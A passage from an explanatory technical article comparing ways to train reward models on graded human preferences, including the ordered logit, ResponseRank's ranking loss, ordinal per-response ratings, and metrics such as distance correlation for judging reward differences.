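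The result shows that the plain model's probabilities are far too extreme. A reward difference of 3.83 implies 98% confidence in the wrong response. This matters to anyone who uses the probabilities directly, but multiplying the rewards by a single constant would correct much of the problem. Dividing each model's errors by the typical size of its reward differences on all pairs would give a more informative comparison.

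The fall in the number of errors is more interesting because it doesn't depend on scale. However, 282 errors in about 3,000 pairs would be an accuracy of roughly 91%, but the same configuration averages 84.3% in the main table and exceeds 90% only on ordinary chat, one of the benchmark's smaller categories. The error analysis may therefore have used a different checkpoint or a subset of the benchmark.

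### Using only the order of the strengths

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, avoids modelling thresholds. It sorts several comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order.

Suppose an annotator reports a clear preference in one pair and a slight preference in another. Let s₁ and s₂ be the model's reward differences for the two pairs, each measured in favour of the preferred response. ResponseRank adds an imaginary third item with a fixed score of 0 and computes the probability of the correct order with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings:

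P(clear, slight, zero) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The probability is 0.49 when s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, and 0.22 when the two values are swapped. The item with score 0 makes the model learn the direction of each preference, because both reward differences must be positive to rank above it. If the list has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

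Unlike margins and weights, this loss can reduce the reward difference for a slight preference. If the slight and clear preferences both have a difference of 2, its slope for the slight one is 0.47 − 0.12 = 0.35, and a positive slope means training lowers the difference. A slight preference therefore acts as an upper limit on Δ, but only relative to the clear preference in the same list.

On MultiPref, using the strengths that annotators stated gave only a small gain. Kaufmann and colleagues got a larger gain by using the agreement among the four people who judged each pair. They scored agreement by averaging the four votes, counting a clear preference as 1, a slight preference as ½, and votes for the other response as negative. Four slight preferences for the same response score 0.5, the same as three clear preferences against one. Ranking pairs by this score raised accuracy on RewardBench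 2 from 52.6% to 55.6%, averaged over thirty runs. This method also matched the plain loss with about 30% fewer pairs, although each pair needed four annotators.

The gain seems to come mostly from agreement. The results changed little when a slight preference counted ¼ or ¾ instead of ½. How the loss uses the scores also matters, because turning them into soft labels improved accuracy by only 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

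Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a control that Afsharrad and colleagues did not. They trained ResponseRank with random strengths but kept the direction of each preference. On new MultiPref pairs, this model reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for the plain loss. The strengths contained no information, so the ranking loss must have helped in some other way, probably by reducing overfitting. Training with the plain loss for two passes through the data instead of three helped even more, raising its accuracy to 74.2%. On RewardBench 2, random strengths reduced accuracy to 47.7%. An improvement from a new loss therefore doesn't show that the model has learned from the grades. Shuffling the strengths within each direction and retraining would be an easy check on the ordered logit as well.

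### Predicting a rating for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the ordered scale on the responses instead of on the comparison. The reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, which it reads off the language model's own probabilities for those digits. If p₁(s) is the probability that the first response has rating s, and S₂ is the second response's rating, then

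P(first preferred) = Σ_s p₁(s) × P(S₂ < s)

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and the reward is the average rating. For example, if the first response has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the second is certain to get a 5, then the probability that the first is preferred is 0.6 and the probability of equal ratings is 0.4. The probability of equal ratings could serve as the probability of a tie, but training on yes/no preferences pushes it towards zero.

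The ratings have a fixed range, so the rewards can't grow without limit. But yes/no labels don't determine how far apart the ratings should be. The loss is zero if the model assigns probability 1 to a rating of 6 for the preferred response and 5 for the other, and it is also zero for ratings of 9 and 1.

The paper addresses this by adding labels that classify individual responses as bad (rated 1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9). These labels provide information about the level of quality, which pairwise grades cannot. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they raised accuracy on a benchmark of verifiably correct answers from 66.1% to 67.3% but lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%. The paper suggests that the mixed results may be due to errors in the labels, which came mostly from an AI system.

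With the same 32-billion-parameter language model, replacing the rating loss with the Bradley–Terry loss reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. In a test on role-playing conversations, the paper also compares its method with a weighted loss, which it calls a "margin" baseline. After training on role-playing and general data, the model with the weighted loss ordered 75.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.4% for the rating model without quality labels and 75.8% with them. None of these experiments used graded comparisons, so they can't show whether a rating model would learn more from grades than the ordered logit does.

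### Do better reward differences train better policies?

Afsharrad and colleagues did not train a language model on their rewards. They describe how to build the ordered logit into DPO but leave testing it to future work. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test, a replication of their comparison, or a version with much larger models. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses preference strengths in policy training, but with margins set by hand. Its default margins are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which assumes equal steps between grades.

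The closest evidence comes from Kaufmann and colleagues, who trained policies on ResponseRank rewards in four simulated control tasks. Three involve moving a simulated body, and the fourth involves merging into motorway traffic. The researchers generated the comparisons and their strengths from each task's true reward function, and averaged each result over five runs.

Without added noise, ResponseRank's policies achieved a higher final reward than the plain loss's in three of the four tasks, but only the difference in the merging task was clearly beyond chance. In that task, ResponseRank scored 12.1 and the plain loss 11.6, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3. ResponseRank kept this advantage at all three noise levels. In one of the walking tasks, it did worse than the plain loss at the two highest noise levels.

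Accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two reward models in the merging task. ResponseRank's model ordered 84.3% of pairs correctly and the plain model 84.5%. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that ResponseRank's model had learned better-shaped rewards, though they didn't measure the shape directly.

### Why accuracy misses the size of a difference

Accuracy on pairs depends only on the sign of each predicted reward difference. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A reward model that scores them 0, 2.9 and 3 gets every pair right. With a KL penalty of strength 1, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of the best response against the second best by 7.4 if it used the true rewards, but by only 1.1 if it used the predicted ones.

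Better reward differences can still improve accuracy indirectly. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, if someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, we can infer that they prefer B to C. A network that fits the strengths of preference may therefore order new pairs better. A gain in accuracy is thus weak evidence of better differences, but it could equally come from less overfitting, as it did with random strengths.

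To measure how well a model predicts the sizes of reward differences, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation. It is the correlation, over random pairs, between the true and predicted reward differences, ignoring their signs. A value of 1 means the predicted sizes are a perfect linear function of the true ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Changing the unit of reward doesn't affect the correlation, so it avoids the problem with the 87% figure.

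ResponseRank was tested on artificial data with known rewards, where simulated judges chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities and decided faster when the difference in reward was larger. After fifty comparisons, the plain yes/no loss reached a correlation of 0.53, and ResponseRank, which also used the response times, reached 0.68. A network can therefore learn something about the size of reward differences from yes/no labels alone, as expected from the agreement argument, but it learns more when it also has a signal of preference strength.

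When each prompt has only one pair, the measure can miss errors in the predicted differences, because a correlation ignores any constant added to all of them. Margins add something close to a constant. The margin loss's fitted differences of 2.81, 4.59 and 6.03 are far from proportional to the true differences of 1, 2 and 3, but the correlation is still 0.998. A plot of predicted against true differences would show the problem, because the points should lie on a straight line through zero.

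True rewards are rarely available for real text. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on all the data and treating its rewards as the truth when evaluating models trained on less. This would favour any loss that shares the Bradley–Terry model's errors. Researchers could instead treat an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards, as Liu, Pan and colleagues did for soft labels. They could then generate grades from several models of the judge and train on those grades with each loss. Because they would know the correct reward differences, they could measure how each loss performs when its assumptions fail.

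With real judges, the log score on new grades is the most practical measure, once the developer has corrected each reward model's scale and thresholds. It uses the whole distribution of grades, so a model that picks every winner but misjudges how strong the preferences are will score badly. But a model can also improve its score by predicting how annotators use the scale, so if their thresholds shift with the task, the model with the best log score may have the wrong differences between tasks.

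A more direct test would show people two prompts, each with a weaker and a stronger response, and ask which improvement matters more. A reward model would pass if it usually gave that improvement the larger difference in reward. The answers wouldn't depend on the judges' own thresholds, and RLHF makes the same trade-off between improvements when it averages rewards over prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet which shows that, under suitable conditions, the order of all such differences determines the rewards up to their zero point and unit. People may find it hard to compare a better poem with a corrected program, so the answers would be noisy, but a few thousand could show which loss produces reward models that order the differences correctly more often.
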